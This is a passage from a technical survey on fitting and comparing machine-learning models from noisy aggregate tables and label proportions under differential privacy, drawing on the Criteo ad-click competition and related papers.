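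A holder who accepts larger errors can answer far more fixed queries than there are records. Blum, Ligett and Roth showed this in 2008 with a method that picks at random from all possible small artificial datasets, strongly favouring those that give almost correct answers to all the queries. The error grows slowly with the number of queries, but it grows with n on the order of n^(2/3) instead of √n. The queries could even cover the gradients on a fine grid of parameter values, so the analyst would not need to ask adaptively.

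The obstacle is computing time. In the earlier example, 19 ten-valued features allow 10^19 possible records, and therefore about 10^19,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 records. Later methods keep one weight per possible record, which is still 10^19 weights.

### What totals can settle about two existing models

Choosing between two finished models requires less information than training one. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (Xu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies a case where an evaluator knows what two recommendation systems would show each user but can't link some of the purchases to users. The merchant releases only how many times each item was purchased. The evaluator considers every way of assigning the purchases to users that fits these counts. If one system scores higher in all of them, this proves it is better for this group of users.

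For example, suppose system A recommends item a to two users, while system B recommends b to the first and c to the second. If the counts show one purchase of a and one of an unrelated item d, A made one correct recommendation and B made none, regardless of who bought which item. If the counts show one purchase of a and one of b, the systems tie if the first user bought b, and A wins if the second user did, so the counts don't determine whether A did better.

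Xu and colleagues tested four recommendation systems on data from two online shops, with 50% to 90% of users still linked to their purchases. The table gives the share of comparisons that the counts were enough to decide. All rows use the same settings.

| Users | Exact counts | Laplace noise, ε = 4 | Laplace noise, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,623 | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| 103,507 | 44% | 43% | 28% |

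None of these decisions was wrong, but most of the decisions from exact counts and all of the decisions from noisy counts involved a system that recommends the most popular items to everyone. Almost all users see the same few items, so the counts for those items nearly determine that system's score. When both systems were personalised, exact counts settled only 14 of 168 comparisons in the smaller group and none of 81 in the larger one.

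A single 95% confidence guarantee covers all comparisons made from one release of noisy counts. At ε = 1, this requires a margin of 24 purchases either way for each of the smaller shop's 7,977 items, although the average item had fewer than three purchases. Listing only the 100 most popular items separately and merging the rest into eight groups reduces the margin to about 15. At ε = 4 with 90% of users linked, this grouping settled one comparison between personalised systems that the full list of noisy counts had not.

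A single tailored query would be far more informative. If the merchant could match recommendations to purchases, it could release the difference between two systems' average scores. For 20,623 users at ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 0.00014, while the actual differences ranged from 0.005 to 0.044. But comparing each new pair of systems would use more of the privacy budget, whereas one release of item counts can be reused for any number of later comparisons.

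## Which models can be fitted to noisy tables alone?

An analyst can also use a fixed set of tables to fit a new model. The tables leave out some of the patterns in the records, so every method has to make an assumption about the missing patterns.

| Method | Tables it needs, with label sums | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | One per feature | Among records with the same label, features are unrelated |
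| Linear regression | All pairs of features | The click probability is a weighted sum of the features |
| Logistic regression with a polynomial loss | All pairs of features | Scores stay within a limited range |
| Maximum-entropy model | Any set, usually all pairs | The records have no patterns beyond those in the tables |

### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes starts from the overall odds of a click and multiplies them by one ratio per feature. Each ratio is the share of clicks that have the record's value for that feature, divided by the share of non-clicks that have it.

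In the toy dataset of five ad displays, three displays led to a click and two did not, so the odds start at 1.5. Record 3 has the values 1, B and b. The value 1 occurs in one of the three clicks and in both non-clicks, so its ratio is 1/3. The ratios for B and b are 4/3 and 1/3. The final odds are

1.5 × 1/3 × 4/3 × 1/3 = 0.22,

which is a click probability of 18%. This person did not click.

Naive Bayes uses few tables, so a data holder can add less noise. It needs only the displays and clicks in 19 of the 190 tables from the 2021 advertising competition. If the holder had released only those, noise with a standard deviation of 4.4 instead of 17 would have given the same level of privacy.

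The main weakness of Naive Bayes is double counting. Suppose clicks and non-clicks are equally common, and one publisher is three times as common among clicks as among non-clicks. The correct click probability for that publisher is 0.75. If a second feature gives the publisher's web address, it adds no information, but Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by three again and predicts 0.9.

### Linear regression

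Linear regression avoids this error because it uses the counts for pairs of features. Its squared loss is smallest when the parameters θ solve the normal equations,

(Σ x·xᵀ)·θ = Σ y·x.

Each parameter has one equation. For the toy dataset, the first is 5w0 + 2w1 + 3w2 + 2w3 = 3. The 5 is the number of records, the next three coefficients count the records with the values 2, B and a, and the 3 on the right is the number of clicks. Solving all four equations gives w0 = 0.25, w1 = 0.5, w2 = −0.25 and w3 = 0.75. The model predicts 0 for record 3 and 1.25 for record 4, which isn't a valid probability.

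With noisy tables, the analyst has S + E instead of the matrix S = Σ x·xᵀ, and Σ y·x + e instead of the label sums. Wang's *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018) gives the resulting error in the parameters as

(S + E)⁻¹ · (e − E·θ).

The inverse can make this error very large when two features nearly always agree. Suppose 5,000 records have the first feature, 5,000 have the second and 4,990 have both. The eigenvalues of S, which measure how tightly the data constrain the parameters in each direction, are 9,990 and 10. The large one corresponds to the sum of the two parameters and the small one to their difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 17 in each count gives the small eigenvalue a standard deviation of about 21, so it becomes negative in nearly a third of releases. The noisy loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the difference between the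 two parameters grows.

The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix. With λ = 100, the eigenvalues in the example become 10,090 and 110, and noise is very unlikely to make either negative. The penalty also biases the estimates, shrinking the difference between the two parameters to about a tenth of its true size but their sum by only 1%.

Wang's method, AdaSSP, uses part of the privacy budget to estimate the smallest eigenvalue, then chooses λ from the estimate. An analyst with published tables can estimate the eigenvalue from the noisy matrix without using any more of the budget. In Wang's tests at ε = 1, regularisation mattered most on a dataset of cars' fuel consumption. The test error there was 0.022 without privacy, 0.044 with AdaSSP and 0.169 with plain noisy totals, while a trivial predictor scored 0.113. On a dataset of airfoil measurements,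 plain noisy totals had a slightly lower error than AdaSSP, 0.054 against 0.059.

*On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (Aryanfard, Henzinger and Rostamkhani, 2026) gives a counterexample to AdaSSP's original accuracy guarantee and proves a corrected guarantee for a slightly modified version of the method. With d features, the total squared loss exceeds the minimum by at most the order of √d/ε, ignoring factors for δ and the size of the data values and parameters. This bound does not grow with the number of records, so the bound on excess loss per record shrinks as records are added. The paper also proves that when the parameters must lie within fixed limits, no private method can do much better than √d in the worst case.

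### Logistic regression with a polynomial loss

The log loss has no finite list of sufficient statistics, but a polynomial approximation to it does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanism*, expand the loss around a score of zero and drop every term above the second degree:

ln(1 + e^s) − y·s ≈ ln 2 + s/2 + s²/8 − y·s.

Summed over all records, the coefficients of this polynomial are counts of values, counts of pairs and label sums. The sum is smallest when

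(Σ x·xᵀ)·θ = 4 · Σ (y − 1/2)·x.

These are the normal equations again, with the labels recoded as −1/2 and 1/2 and the result multiplied by four. The approximation therefore ranks records in the same order as linear regression, but it always gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues show that the approximation adds at most 0.015 to the average loss if all scores lie between −1 and 1. More data does not reduce this error. Click models need scores outside that range, since a click rate of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. If w0 is its only parameter, the approximate model instead gives a score of 4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −1.6, so it predicts a click rate of 17%. It predicts a sales rate of 12% for the competition data, where sales followed about 0.5% of displays.

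Ferrando and Sheldon use a different quadratic, a Chebyshev approximation, which spreads the error over scores from −6 to 6. It roughly doubles the parameters and leaves the ranking unchanged. With this approximation, the model with only w0 predicts about 4% when the true click rate is 10%. They measured accuracy by AUC, which doesn't show this kind of error because it depends only on the ranking. On AUC, their method clearly beat objective perturbation at small ε and came close at larger ε, even though objective perturbation uses the records.

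A fourth-degree polynomial would approximate the log loss more closely, but it requires tables for combinations of four features. With 19 features, there are 3,876 such combinations.

The original functional mechanism also adds far more noise than necessary. It scales each record's features to a length of at most 1, then adds Laplace noise with scale (d²/4 + 3d)/ε to each coefficient. For d = 100 features and ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 4,000. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4 is enough at δ = 10^(−5), because one record changes the coefficients by only a small L2 distance.

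### The maximum-entropy model

Gilotte and colleagues keep the exact logistic formula and model the distribution of the features instead. Let φ(x) be a list with one entry per table row, equal to 1 if record x counts towards that row and 0 otherwise. The model gives each possible record and label the probability

P(x, y) = exp(φ(x)·μ + y·φ(x)·θ) / Z.

The parameters μ control how common each combination of values is, and the parameters θ control how likely each combination is to lead to a click. Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible records and labels, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum plus a constant.

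For n records, the log-likelihood is

d·μ + c·θ − n·ln Z,

where d lists the record counts in the tables and c lists the label sums. Z depends only on the parameters, so the records affect the likelihood only through d and c. The tables are therefore sufficient statistics, and an analyst who has them can fit this model as well as someone with every record.

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to μ is d minus its expected value under the current model, and the gradient with respect to θ is c minus its expected value. In the toy dataset with all parameters at zero, every combination is equally likely, so the expected counts in each row of a pairwise table are 1.25 records and 0.625 clicks. The row for B and a has two records and two clicks. Its gradient entries are 0.75 and 1.375, so training makes this combination more common in the model and more likely to lead to a click. The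 row for A and a is empty, so its entries are −1.25 and −0.625.

Training stops when the model's expected tables match the observed ones. Of the many distributions that match them, the trained model is the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out. If the analyst has only one table per feature, the result is Naive Bayes.

### Training by sampling

The expected tables are sums over all possible records, which are usually far too many to add up one by one. Gilotte and colleagues estimate these sums from a set of artificial records, using a method called persistent contrastive divergence. The method runs in rounds of four steps each.

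1. Draw a new label for every artificial record, using the current model and the record's features.
2. Redraw each feature in turn, given the label and the other features.
3. Add up the artificial records into tables and scale them to the size of the real dataset.
4. Change μ and θ according to the difference between the real and artificial tables.

The first two steps need only the relative probabilities of a few options, so Z cancels out. The next round starts from the same artificial records, so the analyst doesn't have to generate good samples from scratch. In effect, the artificial records supply the prediction sum that the analyst can't compute from tables.

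To predict a click, the analyst applies Bayes' rule and divides the probability of the record with label 1 by its total probability with either label. The terms in μ and Z cancel, which leaves

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ(x)·θ)).

With pairwise tables, this is a logistic regression with a parameter for every pair of values. Because μ does not appear in the formula, Gilotte and colleagues penalise large values of μ only lightly, while penalising large values of θ heavily. On a bank marketing dataset, raising the penalty on μ from 1 to 64 lowered the best score from 0.421 to 0.406.

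### Results with tables and with full records

The table gives scores equivalent to normalised cross-entropy on test data. The logistic regression has the same form as the maximum-entropy model but trains on the full records.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Maximum entropy | Naive Bayes | Best model with two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.213 | 0.297 |
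| Bank marketing | 0.427 | 0.421 | 0.189 | 0.318 |
| Criteo attribution | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| Criteo competition, original features | 0.311 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.139 |
| Criteo competition, re-encoded features | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.191 | 0.168 |

The maximum-entropy model nearly matches logistic regression on the first three datasets and scores far higher than Naive Bayes on all three. The Naive Bayes scores overstate its performance, because Gilotte and colleagues stopped its training when it did best on the test data.

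The gap is wider on the competition data, where some features have many values and are strongly correlated with one another. Hashing the tables to a manageable size lost part of this correlation, so the 0.265 comes from a model without these features. For the last row, Gilotte and colleagues instead grouped the values of each of these features by frequency and click rate into fewer than 1,000 groups, which closed more than half the gap.

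However, they calculated the groups from four million individual records that they had set aside. When they used the published noisy tables instead, the method didn't work well, partly because merging rows adds up their noise. If 10,000 rows each have noise with a standard deviation of 17, their sum has noise with a standard deviation of 1,700. They also used individual records to choose the penalties and other settings, so the scores are higher than an analyst with only tables could expect.

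Gilotte and colleagues developed the method for tables without noise and left noisy tables to future work. The 0.265 came from the competition's noisy tables, but the method could not account for the noise. Training typically takes about 100 times as long as logistic regression on the full records. The largest run used a million artificial records and 500 rounds, and took a few hours on 200 machines.

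### When pairwise tables count the same evidence twice

The maximum-entropy model can fail when a pattern involves three features. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which features 1 and 2 are independent coin tosses and feature 3 is their exclusive-or (1 when exactly one of them is 1). The probability of a click is 0.75 when feature 3 is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0.

The table for features 1 and 2 shows a click rate of 0.75 when they differ. The tables that include feature 3 show a click rate of 0.75 when feature 3 is 1. These are the same pattern, because feature 3 is 1 exactly when features 1 and 2 differ. But any two of the three features are independent, so no pairwise table shows this relationship.

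The model therefore treats the two patterns as independent evidence, each with odds of 3 to 1, and multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1. It predicts 0.9 where the true probability is 0.75, and 0.1 where it is 0.25. This is double counting, as in the example of the publisher's web address, even though the model has a table for every pair of features. It also assigns a total probability of 37.5% to combinations of values that never occur.

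More data does not help, because exact tables from unlimited records would give the same predictions. These predictions have a normalised cross-entropy of 0.056, compared with 0.189 for the true probabilities. The AUC is unaffected, because the model still ranks the records correctly. An advertiser that bids in proportion to the predicted probability would bid 20% too much for the better displays and 60% too little for the others.

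Gilotte and colleagues looked for this problem in the competition data. They took the 12 features with fewer than 100 values and compared the maximum-entropy model with logistic regression on all 220 sets of three. The two models' scores always differed by less than 0.001. This suggests that such patterns are rare among features with few values, but the comparison didn't cover features with more values or patterns that involve four or more features.

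### Artificial records from noisy tables

Usually no distribution can match all the noisy tables, because two tables of the same records may have different totals and some counts may be negative. *Graphical-model based estimation and inference for differential privacy* (2019) introduced Private-PGM, which searches for the distribution whose tables come closest to the noisy ones. If several fit equally well, it picks the one with maximum entropy, which is again a log-linear model.

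Fitting one distribution to all the tables also removes some of the noise. In an example from *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021), making two noisy tables consistent with Private-PGM reduces the total error from about 251 to 213 in one table and from about 295 to 272 in the other. The fitted tables suit linear regression too, because a matrix computed from the tables of one real distribution can't have a negative eigenvalue.

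Private-PGM calculates the expected tables exactly instead of sampling them. This is fast when the tables form a chain or a tree. For example, with tables for features 1 and 2 and for features 2 and 3, it can get the distribution of features 1 and 2 from the first table and the distribution of feature 3 given feature 2 from the second. With tables for every pair of 19 features, the calculation can require the full table over all 19. An analyst with the competition's tables would have to use only some of them or approximate the calculation.

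McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, choose the tables with this limit in mind. AIM starts with noisy one-feature tables and then repeats three steps:

- It picks a table at random, favouring those where the current model differs most from the real data.
- It adds Gaussian noise to that table and releases it.
- It refits the model to all the tables released so far.

AIM also takes the expected noise into account when choosing which table to measure. With a standard deviation of 17, each row has an average error of 13.6, so a table with 10,000 rows has a total error of about 136,000. Measuring that table is worthwhile only if the current model's estimate has a larger total error. AIM has to compare the model with the real data in every round, so the data holder must run it. An analyst who receives a fixed set of tables can use only AIM's fitting step.

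Once the model is fitted, anyone can draw artificial records from it and train ordinary classifiers on them, including types that can't be trained from tables alone. Ferrando and Sheldon found that a linear or logistic model trained on AIM's artificial records did about as well as one fitted directly to AIM's tables. For linear regression, both methods beat AdaSSP on three of four datasets and matched it on the fourth, probably because AIM adapts its measurements to the data.

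### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of classifier on artificial records and tested them on real ones. The table gives the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column is for a diffusion model (a type of neural network that generates data) trained on the real records with DP-SGD.

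| Dataset | Real records | AIM, ε = 0.2 | AIM, ε = 1 | AIM, ε = 5 | Diffusion model with DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Employment | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Bank marketing | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Particle physics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Loans | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

AIM and a similar method, PrivMRF, were the most accurate of the eight methods tested. On the bank data, AIM's score is the same at ε = 1 and ε = 5, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from patterns that the chosen tables miss. The diffusion model's low scores show that DP-SGD is a poor way to generate this kind of data, but they don't measure how well DP-SGD would train a classifier directly. *Where to Intervene* (2026) cites several other benchmarks in which methods that use tables beat deep generative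 models on tabular data.

AIM's running time depends heavily on how the holder groups numerical values. On the particle physics data, it took 18 minutes with equal-width groups and 690 minutes with a method that produced fewer groups. Chen and colleagues think the smaller tables let AIM use more of them, which made the fitted model more complex.

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) tests a single release of counts that the data holder designs in advance for training a classifier, whereas AIM chooses its tables as it goes. In one version for the Adult dataset, the holder divides people into 12 groups by education and working hours. For each group, it releases noisy tables of every feature, separately for high and low earners. It also releases the share of high earners in some smaller groups, such as married graduates who work 40 hours a week. Without these shares, fitting a maximum-entropy model to the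 release would be equivalent to fitting a separate Naive Bayes model to each of the 12 groups.

The next table gives the AUC of classifiers trained on 1,000 records, with ε = 2 for the private methods. In the automatic version of the fixed release, software chooses the groups, and this choice uses part of the same privacy budget.

| Training records | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
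| Real records | 0.855 | 0.883 |
| AIM | 0.854 | 0.883 |
| Fixed release, automatic groups | 0.841 | 0.884 |
| Fixed release, 12 groups | 0.836 | 0.874 |
| Language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| MST, which chooses its tables only once | 0.788 | 0.804 |

A well-designed fixed release can therefore come close to AIM on this dataset. The comparison with real records is lenient, though, because the classifiers in the first row were trained on only 1,000 of the 26,048 real training records. With 4,000 real records, gradient boosting reached an AUC of 0.914. AUC also does not measure the overconfidence that double counting causes, so these scores do not show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate enough to set a bid.

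## How much do a few individual records or unlabelled features help?

On click data from the 2021 advertising competition, the maximum-entropy model reached a normalised cross-entropy (NCE) of 0.265 using only noisy tables, while a model trained on all the records reached 0.312. The best competitors closed more than half of this gap because they also had some individual records, most of them unlabelled.

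### The 2021 competition

Criteo provided about 92 million ad displays for the competition, which ran from May to August 2021 at AdKDD, a workshop on advertising science. Diemert and colleagues describe how the organisers divided the displays at random:

- 88 million displays, which competitors saw only as 190 noisy tables over 19 features;
- a labelled set of individual displays, about 1,000 times smaller;
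- about a million test displays, with their features but without labels.

About 10% of displays led to a click and 0.5% to a sale. Participants had to predict the probability of a click and of a sale for every test display. Of the 177 participants, 62 did better than a model that always predicts the average.

### Click rates as extra features

Most teams trained on the small labelled set after adding features computed from the tables. For each feature and each pair of features, they looked up the record's row, divided the noisy number of clicks by the noisy number of displays, and added this click rate to the record as a new feature. The model learned from the labelled records how to combine these rates, which were estimated from 88 million displays. In the tests by Diemert and colleagues, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) did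 this better than logistic regression or neural networks.

Noise makes the click rates of rare values unreliable. For example, a row with 12 displays and 1 click could come out as 5 displays and 20 clicks, a click rate of 400%. Adding imaginary displays with an average click rate to every row corrects this. With 1,000 imaginary displays and 100 imaginary clicks, the rate in this row becomes 120/1,005, or 12%. The addition hardly changes the rate in rows with many displays.

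### Unlabelled records for the prediction sum

The winning team used a different method, which Diemert and colleagues call aggregated logistic. The tables already supply a noisy label sum, so the gradient lacks only the prediction sum, which an analyst can estimate from a sample of unlabelled records:

gradient ≈ C − (N/M) · Σ p·x.

Here C lists the noisy click counts, N is the number of records used to build the tables, and the sum runs over the M unlabelled records. The list x has one entry for each table row, so the model has a parameter for every value and every pair of values.

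A single scaling factor works badly for rare values. Suppose a publisher received 880 clicks on 8,800 of the 88 million displays, and the model correctly predicts a 10% click rate for it. A million unlabelled records should contain about 100 displays from this publisher, but a sample might contain only 90. Multiplying the sum of their predictions by 88 gives 792 expected clicks instead of 880, so the gradient would raise a parameter that is already right.

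The rescaling step corrects this by using a separate factor for each row, equal to the number of displays in the table divided by the number in the sample. In the example, the factor is 8,800/90, which gives 880 expected clicks and a gradient of zero. Rescaling improved accuracy in every test and helped most when the penalty on large parameters was weak.

### Results

The table gives the NCE of the leading entries and the increase in log loss compared with a model trained on all the records.

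| Model | Clicks, NCE | Clicks, increase in loss | Sales, NCE | Sales, increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 0.312 | | 0.338 | |
| First place | 0.295 | 2.5% | 0.322 | 2.4% |
| Second place | 0.292 | 2.9% | 0.306 | 4.8% |
| Third place | 0.288 | 3.4% | 0.303 | 5.2% |
| Noisy tables alone | 0.265 | 6.9% | 0.284 | 8.1% |

The same team won both tasks. With individual records, it closed about two thirds of the gap between using tables alone and using full records, although most teams also gained a little by averaging several models. Enriching the labelled set was enough for third place, so fewer than 100,000 labelled records were almost as useful as a million unlabelled ones.

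### The cost of noise and the cost of aggregation

Diemert and colleagues later released all the records and repeated both methods with different amounts of noise. The competition's noise worsened the aggregated logistic method's NCE by less than 0.001, so aggregation was the main difficulty. The method did fail with much more noise, falling behind enrichment once the standard deviation reached roughly 1,000, compared with 17 in the competition, and somewhat earlier for sales, where the counts are lower. At a standard deviation of 1,000, ε for a single record in the tables would be about 0.13 instead of 9.5, at δ = 10^(−10). The organisers could therefore probably have offered much stronger privacy before noise became the main problem. Enrichment lost some accuracy with any noise, but then declined slowly as the noise increased.

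More individual records helped both methods. With more than 1.5 million of them, the methods were about equally accurate, but only enrichment needed their labels. Even with tables covering 88 million displays and about 3.5 million unlabelled records, aggregated logistic only matched a model trained on 10% of the full data, or about 9 million labelled records. Diemert and colleagues estimate that the privacy rules are equivalent overall to discarding 90% to 99% of the data, depending on how many individual records are available.

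When individual records were scarce, the tables still helped both methods beat an ordinary model trained on the same number of labelled records without the tables.

### Test features and other caveats

The winners estimated the prediction sum on the test records, so they trained their model using the features of the displays it would be tested on. In most applications, those displays have not happened yet at training time. Diemert and colleagues repeated the training with other unlabelled records. Accuracy fell slightly when they retuned the penalty on large parameters, and sharply when the penalty was weak. The model had overfitted the unlabelled records, even though training did not use their labels. Diemert and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect repeated training on rare combinations of features.

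The individual records also came from the same source as the tables. A real advertiser might have records only from its own website, whose visitors may behave differently. The organisers departed further from a real private system by deleting small rows before adding noise, and they added no noise to the individual records. Diemert and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper limit on what a production system could achieve.

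They suggest that hospitals could use the same approach. Each hospital would publish noisy tables about its patients, and the others would combine these with their own small sets of records.

### Learning from label proportions

Some analysts, like the companies that used Chrome's summary reports, have every record's features and lack only the labels. Learning from label proportions is a version of this problem in which each record belongs to one group, called a bag, and the analyst sees only the share of positive labels in each bag. Apple's SKAdNetwork, which reports ad results by group, is a common example.

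Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, compare two ways to train on such data. With squared error, they are:

- the bag-level loss, (bag's share − average prediction in the bag)², averaged over bags;
- the instance-level loss, (bag's share − record's own prediction)², averaged over records.

The instance-level loss labels every record with its bag's share of positives, which pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose half of all displays have a 90% chance of a click, the other half have a 10% chance, and the bags are random groups of ten. The expected click rate of a bag containing a given display of the first kind is (0.9 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.54. The model learns to predict 0.54 for the first kind and 0.46 for the second. This ranks the two kinds correctly, but the difference between the predictions is a tenth of the true difference.

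The bag-level loss avoids this bias. A bag with seven displays of the first kind has an expected click rate of 0.66. Across many bags with different mixtures, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 fit best. But each bag provides only one observation, so the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that, for squared error, the instance-level loss equals the bag-level loss plus a penalty on differences between predictions within a bag. Their formulas for linear regression show when the penalty lowers error despite the bias it adds. With 20 records per parameter and random bags of five, the instance-level loss gives the smaller error if random variation in the labels is at least twice the variation that the features explain. They also propose a loss that applies only part of the penalty.

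The instance-level loss is easier to use in large systems. *PriorBoost* (2024) points out that the bag-level loss requires all of a bag's records to be in the same training batch, which is inconvenient for models that train continuously on new data.

A data holder can reduce the bias by choosing the bags well. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) derives an error bound for the instance-level loss, and this bound is smallest when each bag contains records with similar expected labels. In the example, bags with only one kind of display would lead to the correct predictions. But the holder has to estimate the expected labels before forming the bags.

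### How many records do bags cost?

*Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for random bags of k records, the number of records needed for a given squared error grows in proportion to k, up to logarithmic factors. In earlier guarantees, it grew with k² or k³. The number of bags needed therefore hardly depends on their size, and a bag of 100 records is about as useful as one labelled record. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this growth when one of the candidate models is exactly right.

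*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to other losses, including log loss. For logistic regression, the log loss of a record with label y, score s and predicted probability p is

−ln(1 − p) − y·s.

The first term needs no labels. To estimate the average of y·s, the analyst needs to know how much labels and scores vary together. For each bag, the method multiplies the deviation of the bag's click rate from the overall click rate by the deviation of the bag's total score from its expected value. As the bag size k grows, the first deviation shrinks as 1/√k and the second grows as √k, so the variance of their product doesn't depend on k.

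These results assume random bags, but real bags are usually grouped by something like region or ad campaign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, propose a method that doesn't require random bags. It compares the model with the observed labels on pairs and larger sets of records, as well as on the overall share. Suppose a bag of four displays has two clicks. Predicting 0.5 for every display matches this share, and so does predicting 1, 1, 0 and 0. But only one of the six possible pairs has two clicks. The second set of predictions matches that rate, while the first implies one in four.

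The table gives the accuracy of both approaches in sorting photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

| Type of bag | Bag size | Matching shares only | Matching pairs and larger sets too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Random | 128 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Clustered | 16 | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Clustered | 128 | 72.9% | 75.2% |

Accuracy drops only a little with small bags here, but a lot with large ones under either method. Some methods designed for random bags did much worse on clustered ones. EasyLLP's accuracy, for example, fell from 33% to 11% at a bag size of 16 because its models ended up predicting the same class for every photo. Ma and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during training, which overstates the accuracy an analyst without test labels could expect.

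In another line of work, the model trains on its own guesses at individual labels. *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026) combines this with the bag-level loss and uses a confidence threshold to limit the damage from bad guesses early in training.

### Do bag totals protect the labels?

Label differential privacy uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but neighbouring datasets differ only in one record's label. It treats features as public, so it does not protect private ones. It suits a medical study in which test results are sensitive but patients' ages are not.

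Exact bag totals do not meet this standard. A total of zero clicks reveals the label of every record in the bag, and an observer who knows all but one of a bag's labels can work out the last from the total. *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation* (Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues, 2023) proves that releasing exact label sums for m random bags of k records each, drawn from n records, requires δ to be at least mk/n. If every record is in a bag, δ is 1 and there is no privacy guarantee.

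Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the number of clicks in each bag makes the labels ε-differentially private. Each label affects only one bag, so the bags don't have to share the privacy budget. Larger bags have less noise in their averages. In the analysis by Javanmard and colleagues, the instance-level loss worked best with the largest bags they considered, which had five records. That analysis covers a limit in which privacy noise outweighs all other errors, so it ignores the bias that larger bags cause.

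Brahmbhatt and colleagues also found conditions under which aggregation protects labels without added noise. For each total, the holder draws a secret random weight for every record from a normal distribution, then releases the weighted sum of the features and the weighted sum of the labels. The part of the labels that the best linear model can't predict from the features acts as Gaussian noise, with variance equal to that model's total squared error. If a linear model predicted the labels perfectly, the second sum would follow from the first, and changing one label would be detectable.

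The guarantee therefore holds only for datasets in which this error is large enough, and only for a limited number of totals. For 132 million records from the 1940 US census, with δ = 10^(−8), the holder can release 247 weighted totals at ε = 1 and 24,706 at ε = 10. In tests with the larger numbers of totals, linear regression came close to the best possible error. A dataset of 1.7 million advertising records allowed only 249 totals at ε = 10 and δ = 10^(−5). Even at ε = 24, the squared error on this dataset was about 1,076, compared with 196 for the best linear model.

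This method also hides the individual features, so it suits linear regression but not neural networks. For those, Brahmbhatt and colleagues propose a version that keeps the features visible and adds noise to a small share of the labels before computing the weighted sums.

### Noisy labels for every record

A holder can also apply randomised response to each record's label and release the result. At ε = 1, this leaves 73% of yes-or-no labels unchanged on average. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies this to labels that record which of two options a person prefers.

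*XMix* (2026) shows that training on such labels is the same problem as training on data with random labelling errors, so methods developed for mislabelled data apply. With C classes, the mechanism is equivalent to replacing a share

C/(e^ε + C − 1)

of the labels with random ones. For two classes at ε = 1, that share is 54%, and half of the replacements happen to be correct.

Randomising labels does the most harm when the label is rare. If 0.5% of displays lead to a sale and ε = 1, about 27% of displays are labelled as sales after randomisation, and only one in 74 of these is a real sale. An analyst can correct a total for the known error rate, but the result is still noisy. For a row with N displays, the corrected number of sales has a standard deviation of about 0.96 · √N.

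Noisy totals are more accurate than randomised labels for common values, but less accurate for rare ones. If a holder released the label sums of all 190 competition tables with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5), the noise in each sum would have a standard deviation of 51. Randomised labels give a smaller error in any row with fewer than about 2,900 displays.

For numerical labels, such as the value of a sale, the holder can add Laplace noise or choose the random value more carefully. *RPWithPrior* (Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the released values to an interval that covers most labels and makes values near the true one e^ε times as likely as the others. The table gives the test squared error for predicting sales in euros on Criteo data. The last column is for an earlier method whose random labels equal the true label on average.

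| ε | Laplace noise | RPWithPrior | Unbiased method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24,660 | 6,303 | 4,826 |
| 1 | 8,854 | 5,743 | 4,631 |
| 4 | 3,552 | 3,229 | 4,244 |
| No privacy | 3,119 | 3,119 | 2,799 |

Both specialised methods are far better than Laplace noise at small ε, but the new method beats the older one only at some privacy levels. Liu and Huang kept only clicks that led to a sale of at most €400, so their guarantee covers how much a person spent but not whether they bought anything.

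Auditors can also test these guarantees. Earlier audits planted records with random labels in the training data, while *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes an attack that runs entirely after training.

### A newer dataset

The 2021 data contains 19 features and no user identifiers, so researchers can't use it to study privacy guarantees for whole users or restrictions on particular kinds of features. *CriteoPrivateAds* (Sebbar, Odic and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset meant to fill this gap. It has 100 million displays over 30 days, with more than 100 features, labels for clicks, visits and sales, and the delay before each click or sale. Researchers can aggregate the records however they like and compare training on the aggregates with training on the full data.

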